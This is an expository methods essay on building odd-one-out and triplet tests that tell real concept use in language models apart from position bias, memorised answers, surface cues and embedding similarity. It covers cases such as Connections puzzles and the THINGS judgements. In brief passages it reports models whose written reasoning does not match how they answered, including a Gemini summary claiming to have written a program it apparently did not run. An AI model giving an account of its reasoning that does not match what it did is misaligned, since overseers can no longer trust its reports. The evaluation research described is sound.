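If the test doesn't need letters, the tester should leave them out and have the model write the word. Huynh tried lettered options on small models, in 32 combinations of model, question type and label style. The model chose the same letter every time in 11 of them, and it didn't stay with the same option across orders more often than chance in any of them. Huynh dropped the format and used answers that repeat the option's text.

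If a language model writes the triplets, testers should shuffle the items in each one before running the test. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models that write multiple-choice questions put the right answer in some positions more often than others, and larger models aren't reliably less biased.

### Colour, shape and the order of adjectives

Order can also matter inside the description of a single item. In *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) gave three models odd-one-out items with two defensible answers. For example, in a set of a green cube, a yellow cube and a green cylinder, the yellow cube is the odd one out by colour and the cylinder by shape. Each set had three to six objects, shown as photographs or described in text. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude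 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, all well behind current models.

Besides "a red cube", Allen and colleagues used "an object that has color red and shape cube" and the same phrase with shape first to describe the objects. Across this and two related tasks, all three models grouped objects by shape more often when the text mentioned shape first. In the odd-one-out task, "an object that is red and is cube" gave similar results, so the order seems to matter more than the exact wording.

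They suggest, sensibly, that people often put the more informative feature first, so a model that gives it more weight may be reading the description as a person would. But a tester who always writes "red cube" and finds that a model groups by colour can't tell whether the model is responding to colour itself or to whichever feature comes first. The remedy is to use both orders equally often, and to state the criterion if the question is meant to have one right answer.

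Set size also affected choices, and Allen and colleagues examined this effect in detail for Gemini. Gemini's pattern of choices was fairly stable with four or more objects, but with three it favoured shape more strongly, and the difference between photographs and text reversed. They found no explanation for this change, and results from longer lists may not carry over to triplets.

### Puzzles the model has seen before

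A published triplet and its answer may be in a model's training data. One sign of this is a drop in accuracy when the tester changes the published order. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a test with several right answers per question, shuffled its options, and all three models it tried did worse. Claude 3 Haiku's share of fully correct answers fell by 24 points. Either memory of the original order or position bias could cause such a drop.

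*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared original and shuffled orders with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the two results differ. If a model gets 15 triplets right only in the original order and 3 right only in the shuffled one, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

Shuffling the words doesn't detect a model that has memorized the answer. If it has learned that the odd one out of penguin, sparrow and bat is "bat", it will answer "bat" in any order. A better check changes one word so that the answer changes too. Replacing "penguin" with "whale" makes "sparrow" the odd one out, and a model that still answers "bat" may be repeating a memorized answer.

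The safest remedy is to use new material, which is why Allen and colleagues photographed their own toy shapes. Drawing words at random from a large pool also works, because few of the combinations will already be on the web.

New items can still contain old cues. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained the same model to find answers in passages of text, using a different question set each time, and measured how far its accuracy fell on questions where known shortcuts don't work. The average relative drop was about 3 per cent after training on the standard set, but 15 and 16 per cent after training on two of the others. Different sets had the same kinds of shortcut, so a tester who writes new triplets needs to check them as carefully as the old ones.

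### A classifier that sees only the surface

A one-line rule tests one cue at a time, but several weak cues can add up, so a surface-only classifier combines them. For each word in a triplet, the tester lists features such as log frequency, number of letters, number of tokens and shared letters, along with how far each value is from the average of the other two words. A simple version scores each word with a weighted sum of its features and turns the three scores into probabilities with softmax, as the vector baseline does with similarities. The tester fits the weights on some triplets and measures accuracy on others. No word should appear in both groups, or the classifier may learn that a particular word, such as "bat", is usually the answer.

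Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, did something similar for 19 multiple-choice tests. They gave simple classifiers the single words and word pairs in each question, or measures of its readability. They chose the best version on validation questions and scored it on a separate set. Because the tests had different numbers of options, they reported Cohen's kappa:

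κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed accuracy and P_e is the accuracy expected by chance. For triplets, P_e is one third, so a classifier with 50 per cent accuracy has a kappa of 0.25. The best classifier had a kappa above 0.2 on several of the tests, although none of the classifiers could have had the abilities the tests were meant to measure.

Any report should give the classifier's accuracy beside the model's. If the model scores 90 per cent and the classifier 36, these cues explain little of the model's accuracy, but if the classifier scores 70, the triplets need rewriting. A high classifier score shows that the cues were available, but not that the model used them, because the classifier learned them from an answer key that the model may never have seen.

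To find out whether models used the surface cues, Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on questions the classifier got right and on questions it got wrong. In tests with strong cues, some models did better on the questions the classifier got right, but the pattern was uneven, and the researchers call the evidence inconclusive. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

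### Models that have the right numbers and answer from heuristics

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, tested more directly whether models use what they know. They asked models which of two things had the larger or smaller value, such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each value. The questions covered ten attributes, including city population and mountain height, with up to 1,000 examples of each. Every pair appeared in six wordings and both orders. The ten models had between one billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

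Comparing the numbers that the models gave produced the right answer more often than asking the models to compare directly. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave better numbers than some much bigger models but made less accurate comparisons. The method may slightly overstate what the models knew, because when a reply contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues kept the one closest to the truth. That choice would not easily explain why the smallest models' direct comparisons were barely better than chance.

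They examined three heuristics. One is order, a preference for the first or second name. Another is popularity, the assumption that the more famous thing is bigger. The third is co-occurrence, which they estimated from word vectors by checking whether a name lies closer to words like "longest" or to words like "shortest". This is a small vector baseline, and it can make mistakes, such as ranking the Mystic River (113 km) as longer than the Bega River (256 km).

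These heuristics often give the right answer, which makes them hard to distinguish from knowledge. For example, the more popular country was the more populous one in 68 per cent of pairs. Lehmann and colleagues therefore noted for each question whether the larger thing came first, and whether popularity, co-occurrence and the model's own numbers favoured the right answer. They drew the same number of questions from each of the 16 possible combinations, so that the effect of one cue wouldn't be mistaken for that of another. They then divided the accuracy when a cue favoured the right answer by the accuracy when it didn't.

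Order had the largest effect of the three heuristics in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position the model preferred (a ratio of almost 2). The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for co-occurrence. The ratio for the model's own numbers rose with model size, to around 1.5 in the largest models.

Lehmann and colleagues also trained a classifier on surface cues alone, but to predict the model's choice instead of the right answer. Its average accuracy was between 59 and 70 per cent, where chance is 50. It predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did, but for the larger models the numbers were usually the better predictor. The larger models followed their numbers most often when the two values were far apart, which is when rough knowledge is enough. The smallest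 models followed theirs at nearly the same rate whether the values were close or far apart.

With step-by-step reasoning, the three Qwen3 models tested gained 5 to 9 points, and the effects of all three heuristics became negligible in the two larger ones. The written reasoning was a poor guide to how a model had decided, since the model sometimes seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to fit it.

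The models compared two things by number, and the largest were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the figures won't transfer directly to triplets. But the results show that a model can answer wrongly even when it has the relevant knowledge. An odd-one-out test can use the same design by asking separately whether each of the three items is a bird, then checking whether the model's choice agrees with those answers.

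### Why consistency is not enough

A model that gives the same answer in all six orders has no position bias on that triplet, but it may still be using the wrong property. For example, a solver that always picks the shortest word gives the same answer in every order, and its answer depends on the words it is given.

Huynh's signalling game shows how wide the gap can be. The model is given a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, drawn from two lists of ten. It must help a listener identify the pair by sending one of six fixed descriptions, such as "about the size of a football". The study tested seven models with up to eight billion parameters under three scoring rules, giving 21 combinations.

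Huynh first checked whether a model chose the same description when the order of the options changed. A high rate of agreement can be misleading, because a model that picks one description 93 per cent of the time gives matching answers 87 per cent of the time even if it ignores the objects. After Huynh subtracted the agreement that each model's general preferences would produce, the choices in all 21 combinations still depended partly on the item.

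Each choice was scored by how much the description would help the listener, with the most helpful option scoring 1. Choosing at random scores 0.459, and always choosing the description that fits the pair best scores 0.691. The models scored between 0.463 and 0.670, and 8 of the 21 combinations were indistinguishable from random choice. One of those eight was among the most item-dependent of the 21. Across all 21, item dependence and distance from random choice had a correlation of only 0.30.

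The result comes from only 125 items, all about size, because the other three kinds of description showed no reliable dependence on the item. There are no human scores yet, and six of the eight combinations involve base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence about current leading models, but even a single clear case shows that consistency doesn't establish competence. A tester also needs a reference that doesn't come from the model, such as an answer key fixed in advance, along with the scores of random choice and a surface-only classifier.

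An older example comes from research on animals. *Entropy Detection by Pigeons* (Young and Wasserman, 1997) describes pigeons trained to peck one button when 16 icons were identical and another when all 16 were different. Young and Wasserman report in *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination* that the birds were right 93 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent of the time with new icons. When shown mixed displays, the birds pecked "different" more often the more varied the icons were, even when every display had exactly four kinds of icon, in proportions from 13-1-1-1 to 4-4-4-4. Their choices followed the display's entropy, a measure of variability that is 0 bits for 16 identical icons, about 1 and 2 for those two mixtures, and 4 for 16 different icons. Their accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that they grasped "same" and "different". Pigeons trained from the start on pairs, with hundreds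 of pictures, did learn the full concept, according to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Cognition*.

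## Building items on which similarity and the concept disagree

Suppose a baseline that compares word vectors gets 80 per cent of a test right and a model gets 90. The model may have used the concept on every item, or it may have compared vectors on most items and done something else on a few. Its score is consistent with both explanations, because the two methods give the same answer on most items. An item is called congruent if the vector baseline and the concept give the same answer, and a conflict item if they give different answers. The model's choice on a conflict item is therefore evidence of which method it used.

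Whether an item is a conflict item depends on the vectors. For penguin, sparrow and bat, the odd one out by kind is "bat". With the first set of invented cosines, the similarity rule picked "penguin", so the item was a conflict item. After the extra cricket reports, the rule picked "bat", so the item was congruent.

The two wrong answers to a conflict item mean different things. The lure is the wrong word that the vector rule picks, here "penguin", and a model that chooses it has answered as the rule would. A model that chooses "sparrow" has followed neither the rule nor the concept and may be guessing. A solver that only compares vectors scores 100 per cent on congruent items and 0 on conflict items, while one that guesses scores 33 per cent on both. A score of 15 per cent on conflict items is therefore worse than chance, which is evidence that similarity drives the model's answers.

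### From a criterion to a set of triplets

The tester has to specify the criterion first, because without one the lure may be a defensible answer. For the birds, it is enough to ask, "Two of these are the same kind of animal. Which is the other one?"

The test then needs members of each category and lookalikes from outside it. The members should include atypical ones, such as penguin, ostrich and kiwi, and the lookalikes should appear in the same kinds of text as typical members, as bats, butterflies and squirrels do. Thirty birds form 435 pairs, and combining each pair with each of 20 lookalikes gives 8,700 triplets. But if each word may appear only once, 30 birds make just 15 triplets, so many short lists are better than one long one.

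The tester then computes the similarities in several embeddings, including at least two static ones and the tested model's own. If a and b are the members and o is the outsider, the triplet is a conflict item for a given embedding when

max(cos(a, o), cos(b, o)) > cos(a, b)

The difference between the two sides measures the strength of the lure. In the bird example it is 0.62 − 0.55 = 0.07. Very small differences can change sign with a different training corpus, so it makes sense to set a minimum difference. It also makes sense to keep only triplets for which all the embeddings give the same wrong word. If one embedding pairs the bat with the sparrow and another pairs it with the penguin, both are wrong, but there is no single lure to count.

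This filter removes most of the candidates. If three embeddings each get 20 per cent of the 8,700 triplets wrong, all three are wrong on 1,740 if they make identical errors, but on only about 70 if their errors are independent. The number for real embeddings should fall in between, since they are trained on similar text.

Finally, people who haven't seen the answer key should answer the surviving triplets, with the same wording that the model will get. This step matters more here than in an ordinary test because the filter tends to keep items whose key is wrong. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong key, and that the vector rule finds the true odd one out 90 per cent of the time. The rule then disagrees with the key on 98 of the 980 correctly keyed items and on at least 18 of the 20 faulty ones. The share of faulty items would therefore rise from 2 per cent of the candidates to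 about one in six of the conflict items.

The tester should also check the items that pass the filter again for surface cues. Atypical members of a category tend to be rarer words than typical ones, so the rule "never pick the rarest word" may work well on the filtered items even if it was useless on the full set of candidates. For comparison, the tester should use the same lists to build a set of congruent items, on which similarity and the concept agree, with similar word frequencies and lengths.

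### A hard distractor is not always a lure

A wrong option can be very similar to the right one without making the item a conflict item. The items in *Can Pre-trained Language Models Interpret Similes as Smart as Human?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) are an example. The researchers hid the adjective in sentences such as "My client is as innocent as a newborn lamb" and had models choose among four options, here innocent, delicious, legal and guilty. They gathered candidate wrong options from opposites of the right adjective and properties of the other things in the sentence. They then put each candidate into the sentence, computed vectors with RoBERTa-large, and kept the three whose vectors were closest to those of the original.

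The filter used RoBERTa-large's own vectors, yet RoBERTa-large scored highest among the models without extra training, at 79 per cent on sentences from general text and 87 per cent on those from teachers' quizzes. Four older methods based on word vectors and co-occurrence scored between 27 and 54 per cent, where guessing gives 25. The lures were close to the right answer, but the procedure did nothing to make them fit the rest of the sentence better than the right answer did. Adding a bat to two birds because bats resemble birds would be the same mistake in an odd-one-out test. The bat makes the item harder, but the item is only a conflict item if the bat is closer to one of the birds than the birds are to each other.

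He et al. also had three annotators check that each wrong option was wrong, but replaced an option only if all three were uncertain. An odd-one-out test should be much stricter, since even one annotator's doubt may mean that the item has a second defensible answer.

### COPEN and the football clubs

*COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the full recipe. Its test names one thing, the query, and asks which of 21 candidates is most similar to it in kind. With only two candidates, this would be a triplet in which the query can't be the odd one out. For the query Inter Milan, the right answer is Pohang Steelers, a Korean football club. One of the lures is the city of Milan, which appears beside Inter Milan's name far more often than Pohang Steelers does.

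They sampled 174 concepts, took the 50 things of each kind mentioned most often on Wikipedia, and combined them into items with one right answer and 20 wrong ones. Five of the wrong answers came from neighbouring concepts, such as birds when the query was a mammal. They then used GloVe to drop items whose right answer was closer to the query than the wrong ones were, which left 9,487 items. They chose GloVe because earlier work had found that its vectors hold a lot of information about which words occur together but little about which belong to the same kind.

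Guessing would score 4.8 per cent. Without any training on the task, BERT-base scored 20.3 and the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 24.8. Training on similar items with different concepts raised T5 to 43.7, and people who had seen a few examples scored 79.5. The models also ranked candidates from neighbouring concepts above the others, so they were better at telling a mammal from a country than a mammal from a bird. All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

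Peng and colleagues left 688 items out of their main test because the query and the answer shared a word, as in Stanford University and University of California. BERT-base scored 68.9 per cent on these items, compared with 20.3 on the main test, and BART-base scored 75.9, compared with 14.4. Results also depended heavily on the scoring rule. BERT-base scored 20.3 per cent on the main test when the researchers scored each sentence by the probability of the query's name, 11.3 when they scored the whole sentence, and 7.5 when they scored the candidate's name. For each model, they reported the result from the best rule.

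A low score on this test is hard to interpret because the filter discarded the congruent items. A model that picks Milan may be following association, or it may never have learned what Pohang Steelers is, and we can't tell which without congruent items of the same difficulty. People missed a fifth of the items, which suggests that obscure names account for part of the difficulty. Peng and colleagues also warn that even a good score would not guarantee that a model understands concepts.

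### Words with two meanings

Ambiguous words are an easy way to make similarity and the concept disagree for static embeddings, which have one vector for all of a word's meanings. Eyal, Sadde and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Substitution-based Word Sense Induction*, took the 25 groups that Andersen and colleagues had built from unambiguous words and replaced one member of each with an ambiguous one. They put "nike", the goddess of victory, in the group with Zeus, Hades, Poseidon and other Greek gods, but the word mostly appears in text about shoes. Each group has eight outliers, which gives 200 items.

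GloVe found the outlier in 65 per cent of these groups and word2vec in 68 per cent. The best ordinary word2vec vectors had found it in 88.8 per cent of the original groups, so changing one word in eight seems to have lowered accuracy by about 20 points, although the two studies trained their vectors separately and Eyal and colleagues also changed a few other words. GloVe's outlier position percentage was 93.3, which implies that missed outliers ranked about one and a half places too low on average. In most misses, then, the ambiguous member probably ranked first and the true outlier second.

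Eyal and colleagues also built vectors that distinguish a word's meanings. They used BERT to generate five substitutes for each word in English Wikipedia and grouped substitutes that tended to appear together. For "bass", one group included guitar and bassist, and another included fish and perch. They then labelled each occurrence of a word with the group it matched best and trained word2vec on the labelled text. The new vectors scored 86 per cent.

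That result limits what such items can show. A rule fails on ambiguous words only because two meanings share one vector, and better vectors prevent most of these failures without any change to the rule. The vectors in current language models already vary with context, so a high score on these items would not show that a model did more than compare vectors. Ambiguous words also work badly in triplets. With crane, heron and bulldozer, "heron" is as good an answer as "bulldozer", because a crane can also be a machine. One heron is not enough to establish which meaning of "crane" is relevant, whereas seven unambiguous gods are enough for "nike".

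### Only Connect and Connections

Puzzle writers were creating lures long before embeddings were available to filter items. On the British quiz show Only Connect, contestants sort a wall of 16 clues into four groups of four, and the New York Times publishes a similar daily puzzle called Connections. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) collected 618 of the television walls from 15 seasons. Each wall has only one solution, but some clues also fit a second group, and sometimes several clues fit a false category that isn't part of the solution. Sixteen clues can form four groups of four in 2,627,625 ways, so a solver is very unlikely to complete a wall by guessing.

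Early language models did poorly on Connections puzzles. GPT-4 solved about 29 per cent, much more than embedding-based methods did, according to NYU's *AI systems' ability to solve the New York Times' connections puzzle*. Prompts that led it through the puzzle step by step raised this to 39 per cent, according to NYU's *Can you solve Connections better than a computer?*. In a separate test on more than 400 games, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fully solved 18 per cent, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Finds NYT Connections Game Defeats Best AI Models* (2024).

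Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, beat those scores within a year. For its *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the FlagEval team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave models 31 Connections puzzles published from May 2025 onwards, four times each. The table gives the percentage solved with little or no reasoning and with much more.

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
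|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal and high effort) | 8.1 | 94.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.7 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.2 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, original version | 28.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 versions | 70.2 | 50.8 |

The best models now solve most of the puzzles, despite lures made for human solvers. GPT-5 scored 88.7 per cent even at low effort. Gemini 3 Pro Preview solved 30 of the 31 in a single run, but some of the team's test material had been on the web for months by then, so the model may have been exposed to the answers. Each puzzle is worth 3.2 percentage points, so differences among the top models mean little.

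Each Dutch puzzle in *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) gives three clues to different meanings of one word, and the solver has to supply the word. For example, "advocaat" is the answer to clues for a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. Any two of the clues also fit another word, so a solver that settles on an early association gets stuck. GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning solved 88.8 per cent, averaged over all six orders of the clues, and GPT-4.1 solved 59.2 per cent. The best model with downloadable weights solved 39.3 per cent. Two native speakers who attempted all 200 puzzles solved 49.5 and 61.0 per cent.

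A high score on these puzzles doesn't show how a model found the answers. Van Noord and Voors built their clues from Dutch Wikipedia, and a plain text-matching program that could search the source descriptions picked the right word from 2,087 candidates 69 per cent of the time. They point out that this isn't a fair comparison, because the program had the source text and a list of possible answers, but it does show that much of the answer can be recovered from remembered associations. Connections has a similar weakness. Its writers chose the lures by intuition, and nobody has to check that the false groups score higher on any embedding, so in some puzzles similarity and the concept may not conflict in the vectors a model uses.

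### One triplet under two criteria

A stronger design uses each triplet twice. With penguin, sparrow and bat, the tester asks in one conversation which animal differs in kind from the other two, and in a separate conversation which one differs in its ability to fly. The right answers are "bat" and "penguin", so a rule with fixed similarities can't get both right, because it picks the same animal each time.

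Suppose a model uses the criterion on a share c of the triplets, and on the rest follows a fixed similarity that happens to match one of the two criteria. It gets both questions right on the share c and exactly one right otherwise, so its overall accuracy is

A = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

An accuracy of 80 per cent then corresponds to c = 0.60, which is much less impressive. The proportion of triplets with two right answers gives c directly. A model that guessed would get both right one time in nine.

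In this design, the same three words form a congruent item under one criterion and a conflict item under the other. Rare words or unfamiliar animals therefore affect both conditions, although one criterion may still be harder to apply than the other. Across the test, the vector rule should agree with kind about as often as with the other criterion.

A model can still pass the test by using a measure of similarity that changes with the question. Born and colleagues' reweighted comparison did this for pictures, and the wording of a prompt can shift a language model's vectors in a similar way. An even simpler method is to pick the word least associated with "fly" when the question mentions flying. The tester should run that rule as an extra baseline, using the vectors for the question's words as well.

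### Concepts that exist only in the prompt

Training data contains so much about birds that it's hard to find a question about them that a model's old associations can't help with. An invented concept avoids part of the problem. For example, a tester could define a morvin as an animal that lays eggs but has no feathers, then ask which of duck, platypus and turtle isn't a morvin. The answer is "duck". If the definition says "but has no shell on its back", the answer becomes "turtle", and if it says "but makes no milk", the answer is "platypus". A model that always picks the animal least similar to the other two would give the same answer each time, so it would get one in three right, no better than guessing.

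The definitions also allow a shortcut. "Duck" is the option most associated with feathers, "turtle" with shells and, presumably, "platypus" with milk, so a rule that picks the animal closest to the final noun would get all three right. The tester can prevent this by having half the definitions name features of the animals that fit, rather than of the odd one out. If a morvin lays eggs and has either feathers or a shell, the odd one out is the platypus, and picking the animal closest to "feathers" or "shell" gives a wrong answer.

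Made-up names also need checking, because a model splits them into familiar pieces, and "morvin" may resemble a surname or a drug name. Pairing each definition with several names, and each name with several definitions, stops any one name from favouring an answer.

These items test whether a model can apply a definition it has just read to facts it already has, such as that platypuses lay eggs. This is narrower than knowledge of an existing concept, because a model could do it well and still rely on association when asked about birds. A model could also fail because it misread the definition or because it lacked the fact about platypuses, so the tester should ask about each fact separately.

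### Estimating how often each route decides the answer

A tester can use matched sets of congruent and conflict items to estimate the influence of the concept and of similarity separately. The psychologist Larry Jacoby introduced this method, called process dissociation, in 1991 to separate deliberate recollection from a feeling of familiarity in memory tests. Let C be the probability that the concept determines the answer, and let G be the probability that similarity determines it when the concept doesn't. On congruent items, both the concept and similarity lead to the right answer. On conflict items, the model picks the lure only when similarity determines the answer and the concept doesn't.

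P(right | congruent) = C + (1 − C)G

P(lure | conflict) = (1 − C)G

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves C, and dividing the lure rate by 1 − C then gives G. If a model gets 95 per cent of the congruent items right and picks the lure on 35 per cent of the conflict items,

C = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60

G = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875

On this account, the concept decides 60 per cent of the answers and similarity decides most of the rest. A tester who saw only the 95 per cent figure could not have known this. With 100 items of each type, C has a standard error of about 0.05, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.70.

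The equations assume that when neither route determines the answer, the model never picks the right word on a congruent item or the lure on a conflict item. A more natural assumption is that it guesses among the three words. Guessing adds the same amount to both equations, so C stays at 0.60, but G falls to 0.81.

They also make a more important assumption, that the concept has priority. It is just as easy to imagine that similarity has priority and the model uses the concept only when similarity doesn't determine the answer. In that case the lure rate is G itself, 0.35, and the model uses the concept on 0.60 / 0.65 = 92 per cent of the remaining items. The table shows what each account predicts for the three possible answers on conflict items.

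| Account | C | G | Right | Lure | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept has priority, no guessing | 0.60 | 0.875 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Concept has priority, guessing otherwise | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.625 | 0.35 | 0.025 |
| Similarity has priority, no guessing | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The accounts in the top and bottom rows predict the same answers, so no amount of data from these items could distinguish between them. A careful researcher would report that the model overcame the lure on about 60 per cent of conflict items, and would call this "concept use" only under a stated account of how the model answers.

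The model may well know a concept best on the items where similarity is also strongest, in which case the two routes aren't independent. This doesn't affect C, because the items that similarity decides cancel in the subtraction, but it makes the estimate of G invalid.

C is accurate only if both routes are equally available in the two sets and the lure is the word that the model's own similarities favour. Suppose a model has no concepts and always follows its own vectors, which agree with the filter on 95 per cent of the congruent items but only 70 per cent of the conflict items. The formula gives C = 0.25, although the true value is zero. Lures that the model's own similarities do not favour therefore make it seem to rely on concepts more than it does. A surface cue that points to the right answer on the conflict items has the same effect, because C includes the effect of every route other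 than the filter's similarity.

### Other vectors and odd items

Items filtered with one embedding can still be solved with others. In the simile quiz by He and colleagues, the options came from RoBERTa-large's vectors, and the best of the older association methods still got 54 per cent of the items right. The tester should therefore keep at least one good embedding out of the filter and run it on the finished conflict items. If it picks the lure most of the time, the conflict isn't limited to the vectors used in the filter. If it gets half the items right, a model's score of 60 per cent is weak evidence that the model uses anything beyond similarity.

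Filtering against every layer of the tested model is the strictest option, but it can make that model's score unfairly low and impossible to compare with another model's. If a model stores the concept of a bird as an arrangement of vectors, the filter removes the items on which that arrangement works and keeps those on which it fails. It seems best to report the results with and without this filter.

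Conflict items may also be harder, because they contain atypical members and close lookalikes by design, and some read like riddles. Human scores on both sets give a rough idea of how much this matters. If people get 98 per cent of the congruent items right and 88 per cent of the conflict items, a ten-point drop in a model's accuracy can be explained without reference to vectors. It also helps to ask about each word separately, following Lehmann and colleagues, since a model that classifies all three correctly and then picks the penguin didn't fail for lack of knowledge. Each item should go into its own conversation, because a model that sees ten riddles in a row may start avoiding the obvious answer.

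### When the model reasons before it answers

A model that writes "a penguin is a bird, a sparrow is a bird, a bat is a mammal" and then answers "bat" has used the concept in the ordinary sense, but it may have reached the answer differently than it would have without writing out those steps. GPT-5 scored 8 per cent on Connections at minimal effort and 89 per cent at low effort. Better knowledge of words can hardly explain the rise, since the model is the same. Reasoning lets it propose a group, find that a fifth word also fits, and try again. Claims about what a model can work out and how it ordinarily groups words therefore need separate tests, with separate values of C.

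Switching off the reasoning mode doesn't guarantee an immediate answer. The *FlagEval Findings Report* notes that many models still wrote very long chains of reasoning with the mode off on another set of word puzzles. To get an immediate answer, a tester can limit the reply to one word or read the probabilities of the three options right after the question.

The written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reached its answer either. On those other word puzzles, the FlagEval team used GPT-4.1 mini to compare each model's final answer with the conclusion of its reasoning. The two differed in 15 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, for which only summaries of the reasoning were visible, and in none of Claude Sonnet 4's. One Gemini summary included a claim to have written a program to test the candidates, and ended with a wrong solution. The model then gave the right answer, which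 didn't appear in the summary.

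## What agreement with human choices shows

Conflict items need an answer key, so they suit concepts whose members a tester can list. Testers can also give a model the same triplets they give people, without stating a criterion, and count how often the model and the people make the same choice. This method can cover thousands of objects, but the score measures agreement, and a model can agree with people for several reasons.

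### The THINGS judgements and their ceiling

The largest collection of human choices comes from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) reports 4.70 million odd-one-out judgements from 12,340 online participants, who saw the objects as photographs. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes an early part of the data, gives abacus, beetle and bison as one triplet. The judgements cover less than half a per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets.

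People disagree about many triplets, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. If 60 per cent of people pick one object, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent the third, the best prediction is right only 60 per cent of the time. Researchers call the average of this limit across all triplets the noise ceiling. Hebart and colleagues estimated it from triplets that many people had judged, and got 67.67 per cent on one set and 68.74 per cent on another. A score of 64 per cent is therefore close to the maximum.

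When the same person saw a triplet twice, they made the same choice 86.34 per cent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because only 16 to 20 other triplets came in between and some people may have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the disagreement seems to be between people who are each fairly consistent, so the word "noise" is a little misleading and many triplets have no single human answer for a model to match.

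The ceiling is also higher than a typical person's score. In the 60-30-10 example, two people chosen at random agree 46 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts the most popular choice would do better than most people at guessing what others will say.

### Fitting dimensions to the choices

Hebart and colleagues turned the judgements into an embedding with a method called SPoSE, short for sparse positive similarity embedding. Each object gets a vector, and the softmax choice rule, with dot products as similarities, gives the probability of each choice. Starting from random values, the program adjusts the vectors to make this total as small as possible:

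− Σ log P(the pair a participant kept together) + λ Σ x

The first sum runs over the judgements. The second runs over every entry x of every vector, and no entry may be negative. The constant λ sets the penalty for each unit of x, so an entry stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh its penalty. Most entries end up near zero, and a dimension on which every object is near zero can be dropped. A person can usually see what the objects with high values on a remaining dimension have in common.

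The third object affects the choice even though the vectors are fixed. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* gives the example of tomato and milk, which people might pair when the third object is a table but perhaps not when it is wine. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, food and drink, with invented values of (1.5, 0) for tomato, (1, 1) for milk, (1, 1.5) for wine and (0, 0) for table. Tomato and milk have a dot product of 1.5, and each has a dot product of 0 with table, so the chance of pairing tomato and milk is 0.69. Replacing the table with wine lowers that chance to 0.21, because milk and wine have a dot product of 2.5.

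SPoSE found 49 dimensions in the first 1.46 million judgements and 66 in the full data. The 66 come from the most reproducible of 72 runs with different random starts. *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020) describes the 49 as a mixture of kind (animate, building), use (can contain, can tie) and material (metal, wood). The 66-dimension version predicted 64.13 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

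### Models that answered the triplets themselves

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, prompted language models and multimodal models, which also accept images, for 4.7 million triplet judgements on the same 1,854 objects. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, identify the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and both are now several generations old. Du and colleagues applied SPoSE to the models' answers and again got 66 dimensions, which were easy to interpret and grouped the objects much as the human ones do. They conclude that the models' representations are fundamentally similar to human ones but not identical.

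This is good evidence that the models' choices have a stable structure, but weaker evidence about concepts. SPoSE is designed to produce dimensions that people can name, so some of the interpretability comes from the method. Grouping objects into categories such as animals and food also isn't very demanding. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted THINGS objects into broad categories using only their vectors, and static FastText vectors placed 78 per cent correctly. A useful control would be to use FastText vectors to choose the odd one out in millions of triplets, fit SPoSE to those choices, and see how many of the dimensions resemble the human ones.

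*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compares 77 models with downloadable weights, from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, to find out what makes a model's choices more human. The researchers picked 128 of the THINGS objects and prompted each model for 35,000 judgements about which of two objects was more similar to a named object. This task differs slightly from the odd-one-out test, although the researchers treat the two as equivalent. Guessing gets half the answers right instead of a third, and the named object can never be the odd one.

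They then fitted a 30-dimension map to each model's choices, placing objects closer together the more often the model judged them similar. To compare it with the human map from THINGS, they rotated, shifted and rescaled it for the best fit, a procedure called Procrustes alignment, and computed

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (total variation in the human map)

The scores in their charts reach only about 0.5, so even the best models left roughly half of the variation in the human map unexplained.

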